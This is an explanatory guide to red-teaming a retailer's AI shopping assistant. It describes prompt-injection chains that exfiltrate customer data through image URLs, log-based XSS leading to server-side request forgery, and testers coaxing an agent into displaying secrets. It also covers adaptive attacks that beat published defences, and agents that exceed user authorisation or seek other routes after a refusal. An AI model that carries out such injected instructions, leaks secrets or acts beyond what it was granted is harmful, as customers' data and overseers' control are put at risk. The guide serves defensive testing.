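In one exercise, Mandiant's testers typed a cross-site scripting attack into a customer's chatbot. The product cleaned the text before displaying it, so the attack did nothing in the chat. The testers then asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log, which contained the original, uncleaned text. To read the log, the product loaded it into a headless browser, which has no window and is controlled by other programs, and the browser processed the attack.

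That browser belonged to the application, not to a user, so the attack could make requests from inside the application's own environment (server-side request forgery). The testers gained access to other cloud resources that the application used. They would have missed this vulnerability and recorded a pass if they had tested only the chat window.

The developers had cleaned the text for one destination. Logs usually keep the original text because an investigator needs to see exactly what an attacker typed. The program that later opens the log has to make the text safe for its own purpose, but whoever wrote it may have assumed that logs contain only dates and error codes, as the retailer's logs once did.

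The retailer's testers should therefore give each test value a unique marker and search for it everywhere the text might end up, such as the staff log page, the refund spreadsheet, automatic emails and any summary that a model writes. They should open each one to see whether anything runs. Some copies may appear only after a weekly job, so checking only on the day of the test isn't enough.

Mandiant's case also reveals a gap in the retailer's register. As written, A4 fails only if a customer's or employee's browser runs a script or contacts an outside address. The worst result in this exercise would not have counted as a failure, because it involved a headless browser on a server. The entry should cover any browser, including those the company's own programs control, and any contact with an internal address.

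### Flaws in which the model plays no part

A5 covers routes that may bypass the model completely. Testers can identify these routes by switching the model off and repeating the attack. If the attack still works, changing the prompts or guardrails will not stop it.

The outdated FFmpeg component that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in a video product had a flaw of this kind. The malicious file was a playlist, a small text file that lists the addresses of a video's pieces. A video program that follows a playlist requests whatever addresses it contains. Here the program ran on the product's server, so an attacker could list internal addresses and have the server request them.

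The product team installed a version of FFmpeg without the known flaw and moved the component into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation limits what an attacker could do with any other flaw. It probably had little effect on the product, because a video converter that receives whole files doesn't need to contact other machines.

The testers run the same test on the retailer's image converter. Some image formats can refer to another file by its address, so the testers set up a server inside the staging copy, upload a picture that refers to that server and check whether the converter sends it a request. They also compare the converter's version with public lists of known flaws, which a vulnerability scanner can do in minutes. They test the order system by sending it requests from the internet without logging in, trying every address they can find in old settings and documents.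 A typical finding would be a forgotten address for a discontinued mobile app.

Even the largest AI companies depend on open-source components. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a review of threats to products built on language models, mentions a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT that exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

Ordinary parts of a product can fail in ways the retailer's register doesn't cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that an eavesdropper could use token lengths to reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The model had no flaw, and the only remedy was to change how the services sent the answers. A retailer whose customers discuss their purchases might want to add an entry for this attack.

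Adding an agent can also expose an old component that outsiders could not reach before. Many programs accept requests without a password through an internal address called loopback, because only software on the same machine can use it. Microsoft (2026) found that this protection failed in AutoGen Studio, its tool for building agents. If an agent on the machine opened a malicious web page, the page could use the agent to reach a privileged local service and run code on the machine. Microsoft fixed the problem during development, and the affected feature was never in the packaged version that most people install.

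The retailer's order system may well trust requests from inside the company's network on the same grounds. The testers should log in to the machine that runs the chat service and list every service that responds without checking the caller's identity. Each one is a candidate for A5, even if nobody on the internet can reach it directly today.

### Assumptions that fail together

A finding that looks minor may be one step in a serious attack. In the Microsoft operation that ended in the theft of private user data, the testers learned only the names of internal functions in the first step. Those names do no harm by themselves, so a developer might reasonably have closed the finding as unimportant.

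The testers got the names by writing prompt injections in a less common language, where guardrails may be weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that English-only safety training in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but they considered it an open question whether it would carry over to rarer languages.

The script that the testers then obtained through an indirect injection was also harmless while it was only text. It became dangerous when it ran and the functions returned private data.

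The instruction in outside material refuted assumption A2 in the retailer's register, and running the resulting script refuted A3. Getting the data out refuted A7, the assumption that a manipulated assistant has no secrets and no way to send data out. The testers wrote their injections by hand and did not need to analyze the model mathematically. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple techniques combined across a whole system, because real attackers are more likely to use them.

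The retailer's own weaknesses could combine in a similar way. A reviewer who never opens the chat window plants an instruction that makes the assistant look up an order number containing SQL. When a customer asks about the product, the assistant follows the instruction, and the old query returns a hundred customers' addresses. The assistant puts them into the URL of an image, and the customer's browser sends them to the reviewer when it loads the image.

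A parameterised query would stop this attack from collecting strangers' addresses, though the reviewer might still get the current customer's address. A list of permitted image sites would block delivery to the reviewer, but strangers' addresses would still appear in the customer's chat. The retailer needs both repairs, and it would be hard to see why from either finding alone.

When testers demonstrate a chain like this, they should start each step with the previous step's actual output. If the model writes an order number slightly different from the one the database test used, a tester might correct it by hand and continue. An attacker who had only posted a review couldn't make that correction, so a test that relied on it would show several separate flaws but not yet a working attack.

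## Testing permissions, secrets and network limits

Assumptions A6 and A7 concern what an attacker can do after manipulating the assistant. A6 is that the assistant can do only what its user may do, and A7 is that a manipulated assistant has no secrets and no network route to the outside. The testers can check both with the small program that stands in for the model.

### How a correct program becomes a confused deputy

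A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone with narrow ones. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it the right to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the billing records.

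Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler an extra right. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, and its programmers had no way to specify which applied to each file.

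The retailer's chat service has the same problem. It acts for the customer who is typing but logs in to the order system with the shared account. When the assistant requests an order, the order system checks the shared account's permissions, which cover every order.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a user or agent and a resource it may access. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

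(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open the database because it also does administrative work, and it runs the query.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connect models to tools. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model has supplied. For example, a framework may reject a payment to a badly formatted account number but accept a well-formatted one that belongs to the attacker. Developers can add their own check, so a team has to find out whether its own product has one.

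### A matrix of users, tools and records

The team tests A6 by comparing what each customer can do on the ordinary order page with what the order system allows when the assistant makes the request. This takes at least two accounts with different rights. Suppose the retailer gives ordinary customers 30 days to claim a refund and trade customers, such as cafés, 90 days. The testers create one account of each kind and put several made-up orders in both. Some orders should be close to the limits of the rules, because a check may cover only the obvious cases.

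The testers first try each action on the order page. They then log in to the chat window as the same customer and have the stand-in program send the matching tool request. A small matrix might look like this:

| Tool and record | Ordinary customer, order page | Ordinary customer, assistant | Trade customer, order page | Trade customer, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the ordinary customer's order | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
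| Look up the trade customer's order | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the address on the trade customer's order | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund the customer's own order after 60 days | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund the customer's own order a second time | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

In four places, the order page blocks an action that the assistant can carry out, and any one of them refutes A6. The two assistant columns are identical, which suggests that the order system doesn't check who the customer is. Second refunds fail everywhere because the old database accepts only one refund per order. That check is in the order system itself, but the programmers put the checks on ownership and refund dates in the code behind the order page, which the chat service bypasses.

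Having two kinds of account also helps the testers catch a bad fix. A developer might apply the 30-day limit to every refund the assistant requests. This would block the ordinary customer's late refund, but also one that the trade customer is entitled to.

The team should add a visitor who hasn't logged in, and a customer who logs out halfway through a conversation, because the chat service may keep using the earlier identity. The team should also try odd refund amounts. Mellafe Zuvic built a program that checks each tool request against fixed rules, and an early version accepted a payment of NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". A check that rejects only amounts above the limit will let NaN through, because NaN never counts as greater than another number.

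Some permissions depend on the circumstances of a request as well as on the person making it. Many companies let employees open certain data only from a company laptop. In one assessment, Mandiant got an agent to retrieve data that should have required a corporate device. Mandiant doesn't explain how, but the agent may have run on a company server, with the device check applied to that server. A team with such data can run the same row of the matrix from a company laptop and from a private phone.

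### Whose authority the order system used

The matrix shows which requests succeeded. To help explain why, the testers check the order system's own log for the identity recorded with each request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. The order system authenticates the shared account correctly every time, but that doesn't establish what the customer may do. Surapani and colleagues think people should be able to trace every significant action of an agent to a human, confirm that it stayed within what the human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

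If the log contains only the shared account's name, the order system lacks the information to enforce a customer's rights. The retailer would also struggle to investigate a theft, because it would have to match the times in this log with those in the chat service's log to find out which conversation led to it.

Sometimes a refused request doesn't appear in the order system's log, which means the chat service blocked it. A6 then holds for the assistant, but any other program that uses the shared account can still get the order.

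If a log includes a customer number, the testers still have to find out where the number came from. If the model fills it in as part of the tool request, an attacker can get the model to fill in another customer's number. The chat service should take the number from the customer's login and ignore any number the model supplies. The testers can check this by changing the number in the stand-in program's request. Mellafe Zuvic likewise says the model should not write any rule that decides whether a call is allowed, because a prompt injection that can corrupt the call could also corrupt the rule.

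Even when A6 holds, a malicious review can get the model to misuse the customer's own rights, for example by changing the delivery address on their order. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The retailer could add the reviewer to its matrix as a user with no right to look up or change any order, and test whether the tools refuse these requests while a review is in the model's input.

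### Permissions lost in retrieval

Suppose the retailer gives its staff a second assistant that searches internal documents, from warehouse manuals to disciplinary records. Unlike an order, which has an obvious owner, a document may have dozens of permitted readers.

NVIDIA's red team commonly sees products of this kind get document permissions wrong in three ways. The permissions in the original system may already be wrong, and the product copies the error. The product may read the documents through an account that can open too many of them, and fail to reproduce the limits on who may see each one. Or it may copy permission changes correctly but late, so an employee who lost access in the morning can still search the document in the afternoon.

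The testers can tell these causes apart with one marked document and the account of an employee who shouldn't see it. If that account can open the document in the original system, the permission is wrong there. If it can't, but the document's text appears in the model's input, the retrieval store has lost the permission. To measure the delay, the testers give the employee access, wait until the assistant can find the document, then withdraw access and ask about the document every few minutes until its text stops appearing in the input.

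A wrong permission can go unnoticed for years if nobody knows where the document is. Mandiant reports that language models are rapidly exposing old access errors by making internal data easy to search, which lets users find and modify sensitive files. At the retailer, somebody may have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2016 and forgotten about it. If the new assistant showed the spreadsheet to a warehouse worker, A6 would still be true, because every employee has permission to open it. The register therefore needs a separate assumption that the existing permissions are the ones the retailer wants. The team can test this assumption by logging in as a new employee and asking the assistant about salaries, passwords and dismissals.

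Many products fetch the most relevant passages first and then remove any that the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study in which this method still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the base queries. In another study, the database enforced permissions on each row, and leakage between tenants (separate customers of one system) fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap between their figures exaggerates the benefit, but the results still support checking permissions before any text leaves the database. According to the survey, leaks return when the permission labels on documents are unreliable, so a database rule won't protect a salary spreadsheet with the wrong label.

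An assistant's answer may be read by people other than the person who asked. For example, a manager might ask the assistant to draft an email to a whole team, and the assistant might use a document that only the manager is allowed to open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a product should use a document only if every intended recipient is allowed to see it. To check this, testers add a second person with fewer permissions to the conversation and repeat the request.

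### What a manipulated assistant can read, write and contact

For A7, the testers assume that an attacker chooses everything the model produces, and they list what the assistant can read, write and contact. The retailer's assistant can read its instructions, the conversation, product reviews and whatever its tools return. It can write to orders and, less obviously, to the conversation logs and the refund spreadsheet. It can contact the order system, a courier's tracking service and, through its replies, the customer's browser. The testers store a dummy key next to the real ones, put a marked piece of text in the model's input, and try to get either one out of the system.

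NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team found in six months of assessing agents, from coding tools to always-on assistants. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually saw the same four failures, although NVIDIA gives no counts.

The most common failure was open access to the agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but accepted requests from anyone authorised to use the internal network. The testers could misuse the credentials through the agent, and could often copy them for use elsewhere. A team can check for this failure in minutes by contacting the agent from the account of an employee who has no reason to use it.

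Another failure was arbitrary code execution. Many agents have a tool that runs any command. Restricting it to a list of approved commands offers less protection than it appears to, because a coding agent has to install packages and run tests, and both run code that an attacker may have written. An agent that can only write files may be exploitable too, because it can change a settings file that another program later executes. A sandbox limits the damage only if the agent can't edit the sandbox's settings.

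Unrestricted outbound connections let an attacker send data out of the agent's environment. They also allow a reverse shell, in which the agent's machine connects to the attacker's and runs commands the attacker sends over that connection.

The last failure was that the agent could read secrets. The testers found keys and access tokens in code repositories, command histories and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Developers commonly put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. This is reasonable on the assumption that only their own code runs there. Adding an agent that can run commands makes that assumption false, and an attacker can ask the agent to print the variables.

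Network limits made the attacks by NVIDIA's testers slower and less reliable. Without a direct connection, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which meant keeping it cooperative, getting past filters on its output and starting again whenever it began refusing. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were also much harder to test.

But the limits didn't stop the testers from getting secrets through the chat. They asked for ordinary-looking tasks that they knew would cause errors, and gradually led the agent to conclude that the errors had something to do with its credentials. The agent then displayed several secrets. Network rules can't block this route, because the chat has to reach the user. The retailer can close it only by keeping secrets where the assistant can't read them.

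A tool can also leak a secret that the model never sees. Mandiant's testers found that a chatbot's tool for carrying out an external task was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. They exploited this flaw to recover the key that the agent used to query sensitive service tickets. An attacker with such a key may be able to bypass the chatbot and any limits built into it.

The retailer's parcel-tracking tool could have this flaw if it fetches whatever address it receives. The testers can put a dummy key on an internal server and check whether the tool fetches it. If they recover a working key, they should record what it gives access to, whether it works from outside the company and how long it stays valid. Leaking a key that can read one order for five minutes is much less serious than leaking the shared account's password.

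The tests of outbound connections should include indirect routes. Before a machine contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through a name server, and an attacker can hide stolen text in the name being looked up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends restricting these lookups to trusted servers. It also warns that a filter on tool requests cannot monitor a program after it starts. A limit enforced by the operating system still applies to the running program. If the agent can run programs, the testers should put the connection attempt inside a script and have an approved command run it.

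### What strict limits cost

The retailer can set strict limits because its assistant has only three tools and needs to contact only a few known addresses. An administrator could list every permitted connection in an afternoon, and customers lose nothing when the assistant can't open other websites.

Limits are more of a drawback when people value an agent because it can do almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If the limits interrupt work too often, developers will be tempted to switch them off.

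NVIDIA suggests a compromise with several levels of access. The company using the agent blocks access to its most sensitive files, and nobody can override the block. The agent can read and write freely in its own working folder, except for configuration files, and can perform a few listed operations outside it. For anything else, it must ask a person each time. NVIDIA recommends against saving these approvals, because an attacker could later reuse permission that the user gave for a good reason.

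### Asking a person to approve each action

A company could instead give an agent broad rights and have a person approve each action. This keeps the agent flexible, and the person may notice requests that make no sense in the circumstances, which are hard to define in a fixed rule.

Approval by the customer does not defend A6, however, because a dishonest customer who asks for a stranger's order will also confirm the request in the chat window. Approval can help only when it comes from someone who would want to stop the attack, such as a customer whose assistant has read a malicious review or an employee who checks large refunds.

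People who review permission requests may approve them out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

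An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this result when it was making the reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. The reviewer is a language model and therefore a guardrail. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

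People did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They saw far fewer requests than a programmer does in a long session, and each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Either difference might explain the better result, as might the choice of actions.

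Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport without being asked, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem better at rejecting actions that look harmful than actions that look helpful, and an attacker would try to make a request look helpful.

Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated approval requests by setting rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on each action individually. The groups were small and nobody had real money or messages at stake, so the exact gap is uncertain.

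Poorly written approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. One such request showed only a command to run a script, not what the script would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals could reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust in the agent. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, so testers should refuse a request and watch what the agent tries next.

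A person who carefully reviews each action can still miss an attack spread over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself yet complete something the user has forbidden. At the retailer, an employee might approve a new delivery address on Monday and a refund for a missing parcel on Friday. Each request looks reasonable, but together they could give a thief both the goods and the money. The approval screen for the refund should therefore show the recent change of address.

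If the retailer relies on employees to approve large refunds, the team should test those employees under normal working conditions. With management's permission, it can mix a few plainly improper refund requests, made for test accounts, in with the real ones, including some late in a shift, and count how many the employees reject. The register should give the lowest rejection rate that the retailer will accept, as it does for guardrails.

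## What successes and failures in testing show

After the attacks, the retailer has a list of attempts, most of them unsuccessful. If even one attempt got a logged-in customer a single line of a stranger's order, A6 is false, because A6 is the assumption that this cannot happen. If all 200 attempts on A6 failed, it may still be false, since another attempt might have worked.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

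Testers should repeat a success before they report it, because they may have logged in to the wrong account or left an old test setting in place. Repeating it can be hard when a model is involved, since a prompt may work once and then fail 30 times. Testers can instead resend the model's exact tool request from the stand-in program. If the order system returns the stranger's order again, A6 is false, however rarely the model makes that request.

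Failed attacks support a security assumption only for the attackers who tried, the effort they spent and the version they attacked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say that the most a test can do for a defence is fail to prove that it is broken. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, warns that a trial with no recorded harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The retailer should ask similar questions about its testers.

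Managers often want a red team to "validate" a product. An exercise can do this in a limited sense, by giving the retailer a reason to keep relying on an assumption until the product or the attackers change. The red team's report should therefore describe the test conditions, ideally including the model version, so that readers know what the result covers. For example, instead of "A8 validated", it could say "Three testers with ordinary accounts made 300 attempts on A8 over four days, and none succeeded."

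### Assumptions that code can settle

When ordinary code enforces a limit, the retailer doesn't have to rely on failed attacks alone. Suppose it has repaired A6, and the order system now compares an order's owner with the customer's login before returning anything. A programmer can read that code and see that the comparison applies to every order number, including the millions nobody tried. A few tests then confirm that the running system uses this code and that the assistant cannot bypass it.

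Inspection can also fail, because the programmer may misread the code or overlook a second function that returns orders. But its result doesn't depend on how a customer words a request.

The evidence on A8, the assumption that the guardrails hold, comes from attempts to break them, so the number of attempts matters. Nobody can settle A8 by reading code. For example, the wording of the retailer's instruction that forbids the assistant to offer discounts doesn't show how often the model will follow it.

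### How many attempts are enough

Suppose each attempt to get a false discount out of the assistant succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 64%. A customer willing to try 50 times will therefore probably get past a guardrail that works 98% of the time.

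The testers don't know p. If they make n attempts and all fail, they can work out how high p might still be. The usual method is to find the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is called the 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/n, and medical researchers call that shortcut the rule of three.

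| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the retailer's 60 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends a more flexible formula than the rule of three because it lets researchers choose a different level. If the retailer wanted 99% confidence, it would replace 0.05 with 0.01, and 60 attempts without a success could not rule out a success rate of up to 7.4%.

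A8 allows the assistant to comply in an agreed share of attempts, so a single success doesn't refute it. Suppose the agreed share is 1%. If 300 attempts all fail, the result supports A8. If seven or more succeed, the result is strong evidence against A8, because a guardrail with a true rate of 1% would let that many through only about 3% of the time. If one to six succeed, the result is inconclusive and the testers need more attempts.

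Public test sets are often too small to detect rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers eight of them, seven of which have at least the 299 prompts needed to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average would still have a 73% chance of a perfect result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. An attacker who tried 1,000 wordings against that model would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A bound of 0.1% requires roughly 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

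### When attempts are not independent

Published results rarely follow the formula. Some tests report success rates for both one attempt and many, so the two can be compared. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives both rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards.

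An older example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested an agent based on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against five malicious tasks, 25 times each.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
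| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The observed rates are all lower than predicted, probably because each test mixes easy targets with hard ones. For example, if half the scenarios in a test can't be beaten and attempts on the other half succeed 4% of the time, the average success rate is 2%. The formula then predicts at least one success within 50 attempts in 64% of scenarios. The true figure is about 44%, because more attempts don't help in the half that can't be beaten.

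An average can therefore make a weak spot look stronger than it is. The retailer's 300 attempts on A8 might cover ten forbidden requests, with 30 attempts each. If all 300 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% for the whole mixture but 9.5% for any single request. The retailer should report results for each request separately, particularly if some would do it much more harm than others. CAISI's 57% was an average over tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious script, and running the script was among the attacks that often worked.

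Testers can also overstate the evidence by counting related attempts separately. For example, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards in the 129 browsing scenarios that The Decoder reported. If each scenario counts once, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. Counting all ten attempts at each scenario would lower it to 0.2%, but attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so 2.3% is the safer figure. Even that figure applies only to similar scenarios and attackers. Likewise, the retailer may learn little more from 60 rewordings of the same trick than from one.

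Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. They read each refusal, guess what caused it and change the next attempt, so their chance of success can rise as they go. Nasr and colleagues observed this in an automated attacker that learned from its results. Against one defence, it did very badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and rapidly improved them. A tester who stopped early would have recorded no successful attacks and calculated an upper bound on the success rate that did not apply to the later attempts.

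An attacker can also practise elsewhere before trying the retailer's assistant. The retailer rents its model from an outside company, so anyone can open an account with that company, build a similar assistant and refine an attack on it. The retailer might then see only one attempt, which might succeed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a separate test in which attackers reuse malicious pages that they refined against a different agent.

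Red-teamers seem to do best when they develop their attacks on a stronger model. After the public competition on indirect prompt injection, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A retailer that switches to a cheaper model therefore can't rely on its old test results.

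### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Their automated attackers proposed prompts, scored the results, kept the most promising prompts and repeated the process. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

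One defence marked the trusted text in the model's input, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence trained the model to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96% of the time. Attacks on four filters that flag suspicious text succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

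CAISI's red team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The team developed its attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so overfitting doesn't explain the gain. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time.

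These attackers had help that a customer wouldn't get. For example, Nasr and colleagues gave their attack program the filters' confidence scores, which showed it when it was getting closer. They also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence, not how much computing it would take. A stranger who posts a product review gets almost no feedback, so the 90% figures don't predict how often the retailer's guardrails will fail. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is strong. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests that a filter which scores 10% better on such a list is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

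Based on its own assessments, NVIDIA reports that attackers routinely defeat prompt-based guardrails, and it concludes that controls must be enforced outside the model.

It is less clear whether people or programs make better attackers. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected group of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. But Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found 47 weaknesses in one open model with their program, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries.

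The two results measure different things. A crowd of competitors beats a scenario if any one of them does, whereas a limit on queries favours a program that spreads its attempts widely. Wei and colleagues were also testing their own program. Neither result is a reason for the retailer to drop its mix of manual and automated testing.

The human testers should know how the guardrail works. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of any defence, because a test with uninformed attackers partly measures how well the retailer has kept those details secret. For A8, the testers could first run a fixed list, then spend several days adapting their attacks, and report the two results separately.

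### One prompt or a whole conversation

A customer who wants a discount can keep arguing, but many tests allow only one prompt. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could change approach after each reply. The study used 2,006 single prompts per model, or 30,090 in all, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations.

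| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Models rank differently against single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite did far worse than GPT-5.4 against single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. For eight of the models, the single-prompt and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. A company that chose its model from the single-prompt results alone could easily choose badly. In Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times as high as single-prompt rates.

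The extra turns can't explain all of the difference, though. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't make attacks less successful. Yet attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must differ in other ways, such as the harmful requests they contain. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists other factors that make multi-turn rates hard to compare, including the number of turns allowed, the number of strategies tried and how success is judged.

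*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, is a useful check because it counts transfers the agent carried out. On its middle difficulty levels, attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Extra turns made little difference for the other kinds of attack. For example, attackers who claimed authority succeeded five times in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn attempts. Nearly all of the multi-turn advantage came from one technique in one group of sessions, so a single overall ratio would be misleading.

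Conley and Chang tested the models without the standing instructions and filters of a finished product. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its own chat product improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, so a finished product may do better than the bare model. Cisco also chose many prompts because they had worked before, and Conley and Chang didn't check the original grading. Some of their detailed results rest on only five attacks per model, and even if all five failed, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. Cisco sells protection for AI products, so it benefits from alarming results.

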